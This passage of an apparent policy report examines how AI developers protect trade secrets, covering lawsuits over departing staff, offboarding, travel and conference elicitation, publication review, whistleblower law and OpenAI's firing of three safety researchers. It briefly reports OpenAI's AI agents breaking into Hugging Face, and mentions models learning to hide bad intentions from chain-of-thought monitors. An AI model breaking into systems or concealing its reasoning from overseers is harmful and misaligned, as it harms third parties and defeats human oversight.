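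Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that, at a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence for the order, which requires much less than proof at trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and online accounts for examination and to list every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor, or discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that it had deleted the material he held. The order was due to lapse on 7 October 2025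 unless the court extended it.

The order against Li is a strong remedy for stolen files but does less about what he remembers. It forbade him to use xAI's confidential information in any form, but its ban on AI work depended on deletion, which can't remove memories. The judge in *Waymo v. Uber*, an earlier dispute over self-driving cars, went further. According to CCN, the court kept a former Waymo engineer from directing Uber's work on lidar (laser-based sensors) even though he said the files were gone.

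xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI, and Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes what xAI accused them of. One engineer had allegedly uploaded its entire code base to a personal cloud account, and OpenAI later withdrew its job offer to him. Another had allegedly copied a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed future plans. Two had kept work chats on their own devices, and one had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not claim that two others had taken anything at all.

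Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had alleged almost nothing about OpenAI's own conduct. Two of the departing employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they copied files, but she did not think this made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged the copying. xAI also had not alleged that anyone used its secrets once at OpenAI. She reasoned that if a new hire's earlier theft were enough, any company could become liable by hiring someone who had improperly kept old files.

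xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, and said it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed a revised complaint without leave to try again. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

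These rulings concern OpenAI's liability and do not decide whether the former employees stole anything. Lin noted in February that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of them. The rulings put a company that has lost secrets in a difficult position, because it needs facts about its rival's behaviour before a court will make the rival hand over documents. The opposite rule would be worse for employees, because a developer could sue any competitor that hired its staff and search the competitor's records.

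### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026. The other defendants include Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who had spent 24 years at Apple, and Chang Liu, an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. The lawsuit concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but it has produced an unusually detailed public account of how staff move between companies.

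Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and ignored messages about his exit interview. It says that in early February he discovered that a software fault still let him into Apple's network storage, and that he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks. Apple also makes claims about OpenAI's own conduct, which xAI had largely failed to do. It says Tan used secret project names to question job candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring "actual parts" to interviews. Apple could make such specific claims partly because people had left messages on laptops it owned.

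OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI published messages in which Apple staff asked Liu for help after he left. Within a week of his departure, a former colleague asked what Apple had decided about a product, and Liu replied with details of the plan. OpenAI also blamed Apple for failing to properly close the accounts of departing employees.

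The messages make Liu's access look less like theft, but they do not fully rebut Apple's account. No published message dates from 1 to 13 February, the period when Apple says he gained access to the storage. Later requests might explain some of what he opened afterwards. Forensic experts for the two sides disagree about whether he used a file of Apple's secrets in March, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026).

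Judge Edward Davila has not ruled on whether anyone stole trade secrets. In October he ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides and other hiring material, and allowed Apple to question Liu and Tan under oath. He refused Apple's request for early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. At a hearing on 14 October he said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI then promised not to use Apple's secrets while the case continues, and agreed to have 14 employees' devices copied for inspection. Davila approved a similar agreement two days later, which made Apple's request for an injunction moot, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

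On 27 November OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple, alleging that an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, then presented details of an unreleased OpenAI product to Apple executives. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets through that person. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) reports that the trial will begin on 19 July 2027.

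Davila, like Lin, treated departing employees and their new employer differently in an earlier case, which Apple brought against the chip start-up Rivos. HT Tech's *Apple's Chip Trade-Secrets Suit Against Startup Can Move Forward, Judge Rules* reported that he let trade secret claims proceed against three former Apple employees but dismissed those against Rivos, while allowing Apple to revise them. If Apple can prove that OpenAI managers asked candidates for parts, it will have the evidence about the new employer that xAI's complaint lacked.

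### What offboarding can protect

Offboarding is the set of steps an employer takes when someone leaves. Most of these steps protect files, but none stops employees from taking their general skills with them, and the employer has no right to those skills.

| Step | Effect on files | Effect on remembered secrets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| End access to accounts and buildings | Stops further copying | Stops the leaver from learning more | Apple says a fault left its storage open to Liu |
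| Recover laptops, phones and drives | Recovers copies stored on them | None | Liu allegedly kept a laptop |
| Check personal accounts | Can find copies sent out earlier | None | The company needs the leaver's cooperation or a court order |
| Hold an exit interview | Lets the company ask what the leaver still has | Lets the leaver ask what is secret | The leaver may not turn up |
| Restate duties of confidence | Removes the excuse of ignorance | Tells an honest leaver what to keep quiet about | A general reminder may be too vague to follow |

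Personal accounts are especially hard to manage because work and private files mix in them long before an employee resigns. In the messages that OpenAI published, Liu's colleague was still signed in to Liu's personal iCloud account more than a week after Liu left, copying out work files that Apple's team needed. Liu suggested that the colleague sign out of his messages, since his new employer's business might appear there. Both companies' secrets could have leaked through the account, even if everyone meant well.

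The exit interview is the employer's best chance to address the confidential information a departing employee will remember, and a standard reminder wastes that chance. The researcher in the earlier example learns little from a form that mentions only "confidential information", because she needs to know whether the failed training methods count. But it would be dangerous to give someone joining a competitor a precise list of the company's most valuable secrets. A manager could instead discuss the sensitive subjects with her in person and give her only a short written list of broad topics.

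These steps may also come too late. Li copied xAI's files before he resigned, according to xAI, and Linwei Ding had been copying Google's for months. When someone resigns, a company therefore has reason to review their recent downloads as well as close their accounts. That is harder if the leaver conceals the new job. Apple alleges that OpenAI advised recruits not to name their next employer, so they could avoid the "dreaded walk out" and stay for the usual two weeks. Employees have a reason to hide that they are joining a rival if only those who admit it lose access at once. Apple could reduce that incentive by cutting off every leaver's access to sensitive systems on the day they give notice, while paying them for the rest of the notice period.

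The new employer can help by telling candidates not to bring documents or describe unpublished work, and by keeping a new hire off the project most like their old one for a few months. These measures deprive it of some of the expertise it is paying for. Only the old employer can reduce how many secrets a person remembers, by dividing its information so that each employee learns fewer of them.

### Should developers be able to delay a move?

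One argument for restricting moves is that confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce. An agreement forbids the researcher to reveal the 37 failures, but her old employer will probably never know if she does, whereas it can easily find out where she works. Without a restriction, a competitor can benefit from years of expensive experiments for the price of a salary, which may discourage the first company from paying for them. Another argument is that each move makes the secret easier to steal, because it puts the secret in one more company and a thief can choose whichever is worst defended.

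Some evidence supports the worry about investment. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jessica Jeffers, 2024) studied what happened when American states made non-competes easier or harder to enforce. Stronger enforcement led to fewer departures, and established firms that relied heavily on skilled staff invested more in equipment. But fewer new firms started in industries that relied heavily on such staff.

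Opponents of non-competes reply that departing employees spread useful knowledge, and that the industry gains more from this than individual firms lose. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston. One region's success could have many causes, so changes in the law offer a better test. Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently because its legislature had repealed the old ban by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that enforcement reduced job changes among the state's inventors by about 8% relative to inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was greater for inventors with narrow technical specialities, which many AI researchers also have.

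Non-competes also seem to reduce innovation. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared changes in state law and found that a typical increase in enforceability cut patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. This is good evidence that non-competes harm the wider economy, but it is less informative about AI developers, which keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. None of these studies measured whether non-competes prevent leaks to hostile states.

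Non-compete agreements are a poor defence against espionage because they mostly restrain honest employees, such as an engineer who wants to work for a local competitor. They don't stop a recruited insider who stays in the job and keeps copying information, and an American court would struggle to enforce one against someone who had moved to Beijing. They could even increase the risk, because an employee who wants to leave but can't may develop a grudge.

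Paid notice avoids some of these costs, because the employer has to decide whose knowledge is worth paying to keep from competitors. For a researcher on $500,000 a year, six months' leave costs $250,000, little more than one failed test in the example. That may be worth paying for the few people who know a whole training recipe, but most staff do not have secrets that would justify the expense.

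## Travel, conferences and conversation

Employees can take secrets out of the building when they travel, as well as when they change jobs. A researcher who flies to a conference brings a laptop, a phone and what she knows, and for a few days her employer doesn't control the places where she works, sleeps and talks.

### What a trip exposes

Border officials can inspect a traveller's devices, and a capable adversary can reach a laptop left in a hotel room, even if it is locked in the safe. ODNI's *Counterintelligence Tips*, advice from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, tells travellers to assume a device is compromised if customs officers demand to examine it, or if the traveller suspects that someone searched the hotel room while the device was there unattended.

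The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees security at American defence contractors. *Foreign Travel Vulnerability*, a leaflet from its predecessor, warns that many hotel rooms overseas are under surveillance. Intelligence services can use what they record to find personal weaknesses and decide whom to approach later, so any harm may appear only long after the trip.

MSU Denver's *Data Security during International Travel* warns the university's staff that American officials can also search or seize devices at the US border. It tells them not to unlock university-owned devices, but adds that foreigners who refuse a search may not be let into the country. If an AI developer had the same rule, an engineer on a work visa who obeyed it could be refused entry to the country where she lives. If the device holds nothing sensitive, she can unlock it.

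Local authorities can also pressure the traveller herself, for example by making her answer questions before she can fly home, and encryption does not protect against this. The Reuters story *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that foreign governments say China has stopped some of their citizens from leaving, often because of security investigations.

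### Reading other people's screens

A stranger can read a screen over its owner's shoulder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which observers succeeded in 91% of attempts. 3M, which sells privacy screens, sponsored the experiment.

3M's *Experiments conducted in eight countries reveal high risk of low-tech hacking methods* (2016) describes 157 trials at 46 companies in which an observer posed as a temporary office worker with a valid badge. The observer looked over desks and screens, photographed a screen with a phone, and put a stack of papers marked confidential into a briefcase. Staff did not question or report the observer in 68% of attempts.

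The 91% figure is weak evidence about trains or hotel lobbies, because the trials took place inside offices and included taking papers as well as looking at screens. An attempt could also succeed without yielding anything very secret. 3M's *New Study Exposes Visual Hacking Is A Global Problem* reports that observers captured 613 items and classes 27% of them as sensitive, which is about one per trial. Its figure of 3.9 pieces of "sensitive information" per trial is all 613 items divided by 157 trials, so it includes items not classed as sensitive. The results combine American trials from 2015 with later ones in seven other countries.

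The experiment gives better evidence of how rarely people challenge a stranger who seems to belong. Workers contacted a supervisor about a possible insider threat in only three cases. A screen privacy filter is cheap enough to be worth buying even if the evidence for it is weak, though it doesn't protect papers left on a desk.

### Elicitation and ordinary scientific talk

Elicitation means drawing out secrets by asking questions while hiding the reason for asking. A fellow scientist might ask the same questions out of curiosity, and the researcher can't tell the difference. *Foreign Travel Vulnerability* notes that industrial spies like conferences because people there can ask questions that might seem suspicious elsewhere. At an AI conference, for example, it is normal to ask a stranger how she trained her model.

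Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed, because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. A detail can also be harmless until someone combines it with others.

Suppose a developer has discovered that it gets better models by discarding most of its training text and training several times on the rest, and it keeps this secret. It has announced that it used 20,000 chips to train its latest model, and analysts estimate from the model's speed and price that the model has about 200 billion weights. One of the developer's researchers then has three conversations at a conference.

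At a poster session, a student asks how long such a large training run takes, and she says about two months. Over lunch, an engineer complains that his company is running out of good text. She sympathises and mentions that her team kept only about 7 trillion tokens. At the evening reception, someone asks whether she misses the days when everyone trained on everything, and she says she would never go back.

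Someone who has all three answers can work out the method, even though none of them describes it. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 20,000 chips perform about 4 × 10²⁵ in 60 days. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or 1.2 × 10¹² operations per token for this model, so the run processed about 35 trillion tokens. Her team kept only 7 trillion, so the model must have trained on each one about five times. Her answer at the reception suggests that this worked. If the estimate of 35 trillion is off by 30% either way, the number of repeats is still between 3.5 and 6.5.

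The student, the engineer and the guest at the reception may be who they seem, in which case nobody is combining the researcher's answers. None of them behaved suspiciously, so a warning about suspicious people would not have helped her. She needed to know which subjects to avoid, such as the length of training runs and the amount of data, even with friends. The drawback is that people who say little about their own work tend to learn less about other people's.

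DCSA advises contractors to get information about threats at a particular event and brief the employees who will attend. It also recommends checking presentations for protected information and telling staff not to post about their travel on social media. The advice applies to events "where foreign nationals are present", which include every major AI conference.

The timing of a briefing may matter as much as its content. CREST's *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, from a British centre for security research, reports that campaigns against telephone scams that seek information still worked after one week but not after two. If the effect of conference briefings fades as quickly, a short talk just before departure would help more than an annual course. Mint reported that OpenAI frequently reminds its employees of its precautions, including on Slack.

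### From clean laptops to living on site

The simplest precaution is a clean travel device, a laptop or phone that holds only what the trip requires. The company can wipe it afterwards. Any developer can afford this, whatever its target security level.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose benchmarks that first restrict travel itself at level 4. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it.

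| Level | Travel | Remote work on sensitive methods | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | No specific limit | Encrypted, centrally managed devices | Security training; sharing only with teams that need the information |
| ISL3 | No specific limit | No personal devices | Training on what staff may tell colleagues in other restricted groups |
| ISL4 | Approval in advance, especially for high-risk destinations | Only from approved, fixed office sites | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions |
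| ISL5 | Security review and senior approval for risky places; a complete ban for some roles or destinations | None | Only in approved secure areas |

A researcher at a level 4 company could still go to a conference, but she could not open the company's sensitive research systems from her hotel, even over a secure connection. She could not open them from home either, because the approved sites are offices. For many employees, losing the ability to work from home would matter more than the travel rules.

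At level 5, an employee could not discuss protected methods with a colleague over dinner. The company might also require her to live on site or next door, which would limit her unsupervised contact with outsiders and make her easier to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present this as a possible requirement for defending against the most capable states, and do not recommend that developers adopt it now.

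### What clearance holders report

Americans with security clearances are already subject to some of these rules. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, requires them to submit an itinerary before private travel abroad, and their agency can refuse permission if the risk is too high. They must also report any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection or personal obligation, but not casual public contact.

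After a trip, staff who fill in CyberMyte's *Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting Form*, which a defence contractor uses, must also report any unplanned contact with foreign governments, companies or citizens, any suspicious events, and any legal or customs incidents.

AI developers could copy the practice of reporting after a trip with little effort. The reports would let a security team combine small details as a spy would. If three employees came back from a conference and each mentioned the same friendly stranger, the team might see a pattern that none of the three had noticed.

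The rule on foreign relationships would be harder to copy. Mint reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, so a broad rule would require employees to report friendships with coworkers. The level 4 benchmark is narrower and covers only the disclosure of relationships that could create a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion. Even then, a company has less power than a government to enforce the rule. Someone who hides a relationship from the government may lose a clearance that their career depends on, but an AI engineer who loses a job can usually find another.

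### China's travel restrictions

China already limits travel by some of its AI researchers. DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports in March 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. The officials feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that the United States would detain executives as diplomatic leverage.

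By May 2026, some people at private Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials select them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer, and it is unclear how many people the rule covers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* goes further than Bloomberg's sources, describing a requirement for people working in AI at private firms in general.

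In September, Chinese officials began telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says it is unclear whether the requirement applies to the families of everyone already under restrictions.

The approval system is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and China's industry ministry did not respond to its questions. Fortune and Tom's Hardware repeat Bloomberg's report, so their coverage is not independent confirmation.

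China's exit bans are better documented, because the government has published the rules. Since 15 September 2026, the authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving if they are deemed a threat to industrial or technological security, according to BNN Bloomberg and The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules target violations of export and technology-transfer controls. They also allow bans of six months to three years on citizens who return after illegal acts abroad that harmed national security. The approval system, by contrast, restricts people who have not been accused of wrongdoing.

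Investment rules in effect since July 2026 also limit companies' ability to send technical staff across borders, according to *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

### What travel limits cost

Travel restrictions may drive away the people they are meant to keep. Chinese engineers who want international careers may leave before they become important enough to restrict, and those already abroad may decide not to return. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). These are predictions, and the reports give no figures on how many engineers have left or stayed away.

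An American developer would face a similar problem on a smaller scale. It cannot close the border, so a researcher who dislikes its travel rules can join a competitor that lets her speak at conferences. The company would also lose chances to recruit there and to hear about other groups' unpublished work. In the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held, experts who favoured strong measures and those who emphasised these drawbacks generally did not deny either the drawbacks or the need for security. They disagreed about whether the protection outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organisation.

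A travel ban protects against only some of the risks. It keeps a researcher away from foreign border searches and possible detention, but a stranger in San Francisco can ask her the same questions as one in Singapore. Bans make the most sense for the few people who know a complete training method, and for places where the authorities could detain them. For everyone else, clean devices and a clear list of subjects to avoid would give much of the benefit with far less disruption.

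Travel restrictions would fall most heavily on employees with relatives in high-risk countries. If a researcher's parents live in Shanghai and her employer refuses to let her visit when her father is ill, she may resign or go without telling anyone, and a secret trip is worse for security than an approved one. The company could instead pay for her parents to meet her in a third country. That would keep her out of the Chinese authorities' reach, though they could still pressure her parents at home.

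## Publication, leaks and whistleblowing

Developers also release information on purpose, through authorised publications such as research papers, talks and the reports that accompany new models. In an accidental release, someone makes information public without meaning to, for example by leaving internal notes in published code. In an unauthorised leak, an employee deliberately passes on confidential information without permission, whether to a rival, a journalist or a friend. A legally protected disclosure may also lack the company's permission, but the law protects the employee who makes it.

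### Telling a regulator about a secret method

The same email can be a leak or a protected disclosure, depending on who receives it and why it was sent. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer in California finds that a secret training method has broken the system that monitors the company's model. The company has told the public that the system works. She wants to alert the state's Attorney General, but she can't explain the failure without describing the method.

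Under federal trade secret law, nobody is civilly or criminally liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (GovInfo). This immunity does not stop a company from firing an employee who makes such a disclosure.

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report suspected violations to the authorities. But the text reproduced by FindLaw exempts action that employers take against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, an archived guidance page from a California state agency, warns private-sector employees that the law does not protect disclosures of trade secrets.

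SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models, separately protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That part of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no trade secret exception. An engineer who works on monitoring probably qualifies, but a colleague who prepares training data might not, and the company could then argue that it may fire him for revealing the method.

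| Whom the engineer tells | Liability for revealing the secret | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| A manager who may know the method | None | SB 53 if her job qualifies; the general law if she suspects a violation |
| The Attorney General, about a suspected violation | Federal immunity | SB 53 if her job qualifies; otherwise doubtful |
| The Attorney General, about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Possible | SB 53 if her job qualifies |
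| An outside safety auditor, without permission | Possible | Neither California law lists auditors |
| A journalist | Possible | Neither California law lists journalists |

Her position is most awkward if the method is dangerous but lawful. SB 53 may protect her from being fired, but the federal immunity requires a suspected violation, so the company might still sue her for disclosing the secret. Here she can probably point to a violation, because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. She can also describe the failure first and disclose only as much of the method as the official needs.

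When a whistleblower reports a secret to the government, a government office then holds another copy of it. SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secret risks before they share a report with another agency.

### What a publication gives away

A developer that leaves a method out of a publication may still reveal something about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may partly infer a model's architecture from published test results, or from its outputs and how quickly it produces them.

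A company can help its rivals just by revealing that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, without publishing the training method. But it did say that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) and that results improved as the model spent longer thinking. Any rival that had doubted the approach now knew it was worth pursuing. About four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training method. DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement helped.

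Small clues can also save a rival money. Suppose it has eight ideas that might explain a developer's results, exactly one is right, and each costs $2 million to test. Testing them in random order takes 4.5 tests on average, or $9 million. If the references or reported comparisons in the developer's paper rule out six of the ideas, the average falls to 1.5 tests, or $3 million.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes at launch on a model's abilities and safety tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). The public needed that warning, but a competitor could take it as a hint that OpenAI had changed how the model reasons.

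Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reported that OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" in early 2024. Anyone hoping to recruit insiders there could learn from the advertisement that the company was looking for them. Rivals would learn more from an advertisement for engineers who know one unusual technique. Talks are harder to control, because a company can approve a speaker's slides in advance but not her answers to questions.

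### How companies review publications

Publication review is the check a company makes before it releases research. Reviewers look for trade secrets, ideas worth patenting, material that could help attackers and, sometimes, findings that would embarrass the company. They can approve the draft, ask for cuts, delay publication or refuse it.

Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their products on it. The Washington Post reported that by early 2023 Google was telling its AI researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

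In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules further, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. A person close to DeepMind said that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the changes spared researchers from working on papers the company would never approve.

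Some reported restrictions seem to protect a company's reputation more than its methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that staff who wanted to publish on the risks of advanced AI felt a chilling effect, and that communications staff had growing influence over what could be published. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, also complained of tightening limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2025 Wired reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research with unwelcome findings.

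Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company blocked a paper to protect a method or its reputation, because they never see the paper. SB 53 addresses this problem for summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, which large developers must publish when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company could treat its research similarly by recording a reason for each paper it blocks and letting authors appeal to someone outside the product teams.

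### The argument for withholding research

Keeping a method secret achieves little unless the method matters and rivals lack it, would not soon find it themselves, and could use it if they had it.

Companies often can't tell in advance whether a method matters. The transformer began as a way to improve machine translation, and its wider importance took years to become clear. A company that withholds only obvious breakthroughs will sometimes publish an important method by mistake. Withholding everything avoids this, but the company then loses outside criticism of its work and becomes less attractive to researchers who want to publish.

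Companies also can't easily tell what their rivals lack. Rivals keep secrets too, so one of them may already have a method that nobody has published. The more companies withhold, the harder it is for each to judge whether its own secrets are still worth keeping.

DeepSeek's model came four months after o1, which suggests that rivals may soon find some methods themselves. Even a short lead can be valuable in a fast-moving market, which is an argument for a temporary embargo. But if rivals would find a method in four months, a six-month embargo keeps it secret for only four months while delaying the researchers' credit by six.

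Many rivals lack the chips and engineers to use a new way of training frontier models. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many methods for improving a finished model are cheap and straightforward, so a small team or even one person could use them to strengthen publicly available models. Withholding such a method could keep a dangerous capability from people who could never train a large model themselves.

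The rivals best able to use a method are often the most likely to discover it themselves, because using it and discovering it both require skilled researchers and a lot of computing power. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest when a method is hard to discover but easy to copy, or when a rival has plenty of chips but few good ideas. Even if each of the four claims is 70% likely, the chance that all four are true is only 24%, assuming they are independent.

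Supporters of secrecy can reply that a company can publish a method later but cannot take it back once it is published. This is a good reason to wait when the stakes are high and the company is unsure, but it does not justify keeping the method secret indefinitely. Each month, rivals become more likely to have the method already, and secrecy continues to hinder outside researchers.

### Safety research and outside auditors

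Safety research often benefits a developer more when its rivals also use it. An example is research on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to hide bad intentions, so developers try not to grade the reasoning.

OpenAI published an analysis of training runs in which it had accidentally graded chains of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Other developers could now check their own training for it. The analysis also revealed that OpenAI used language models to score transcripts during training, but this gave away little because the practice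 was already common.

Safety research can also be commercially valuable, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began partly as safety work. A company that published all its safety research would sometimes help competitors build better products.

Developers can show confidential material to outside auditors, who publish their conclusions without the secrets. After its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Their report showed the scale of the attack. Auditors with this access become insiders themselves, and the employees who work with them need to know what they may share.

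### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about a feature of Astra's design that makes its reasoning harder to read. It suspected three safety researchers, whom it later fired, of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Security staff asked to see the three researchers' personal phones and found that some chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, used disappearing messages.

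All three deny being the source of the article. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

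Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. The letter said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told an executive.

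OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

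Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a rule about communication channels without revealing anything valuable. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, including the risk of revealing the same secrets again, but outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair unless it explains what the researchers shared. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because they are a sensible precaution against phone theft but also delete evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicions.

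The researchers warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wang later said she feared that employees would not tell auditors what was happening, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported. That would undermine the audits, because outside auditors depend on staff to tell them which records matter. No public evidence yet shows whether employees have become more guarded.

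In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, their letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Clear rules would also help OpenAI's security by making it easier to tell a deliberate leak from a misunderstanding.

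OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says OpenAI told him it fired him, rather than warning him, because of a memo about its weak security. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that he had sent the memo to the board after a security incident.

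### Whistleblower protection

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. One of them, Kokotajlo, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it had cancelled such terms for everyone. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements could also penalise staff for going to the authorities, Press Herald reported in *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to go to the authorities.

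SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop qualifying employees from reporting certain dangers. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve an AI system helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, whereas New York protects employees who report a serious danger to one person.

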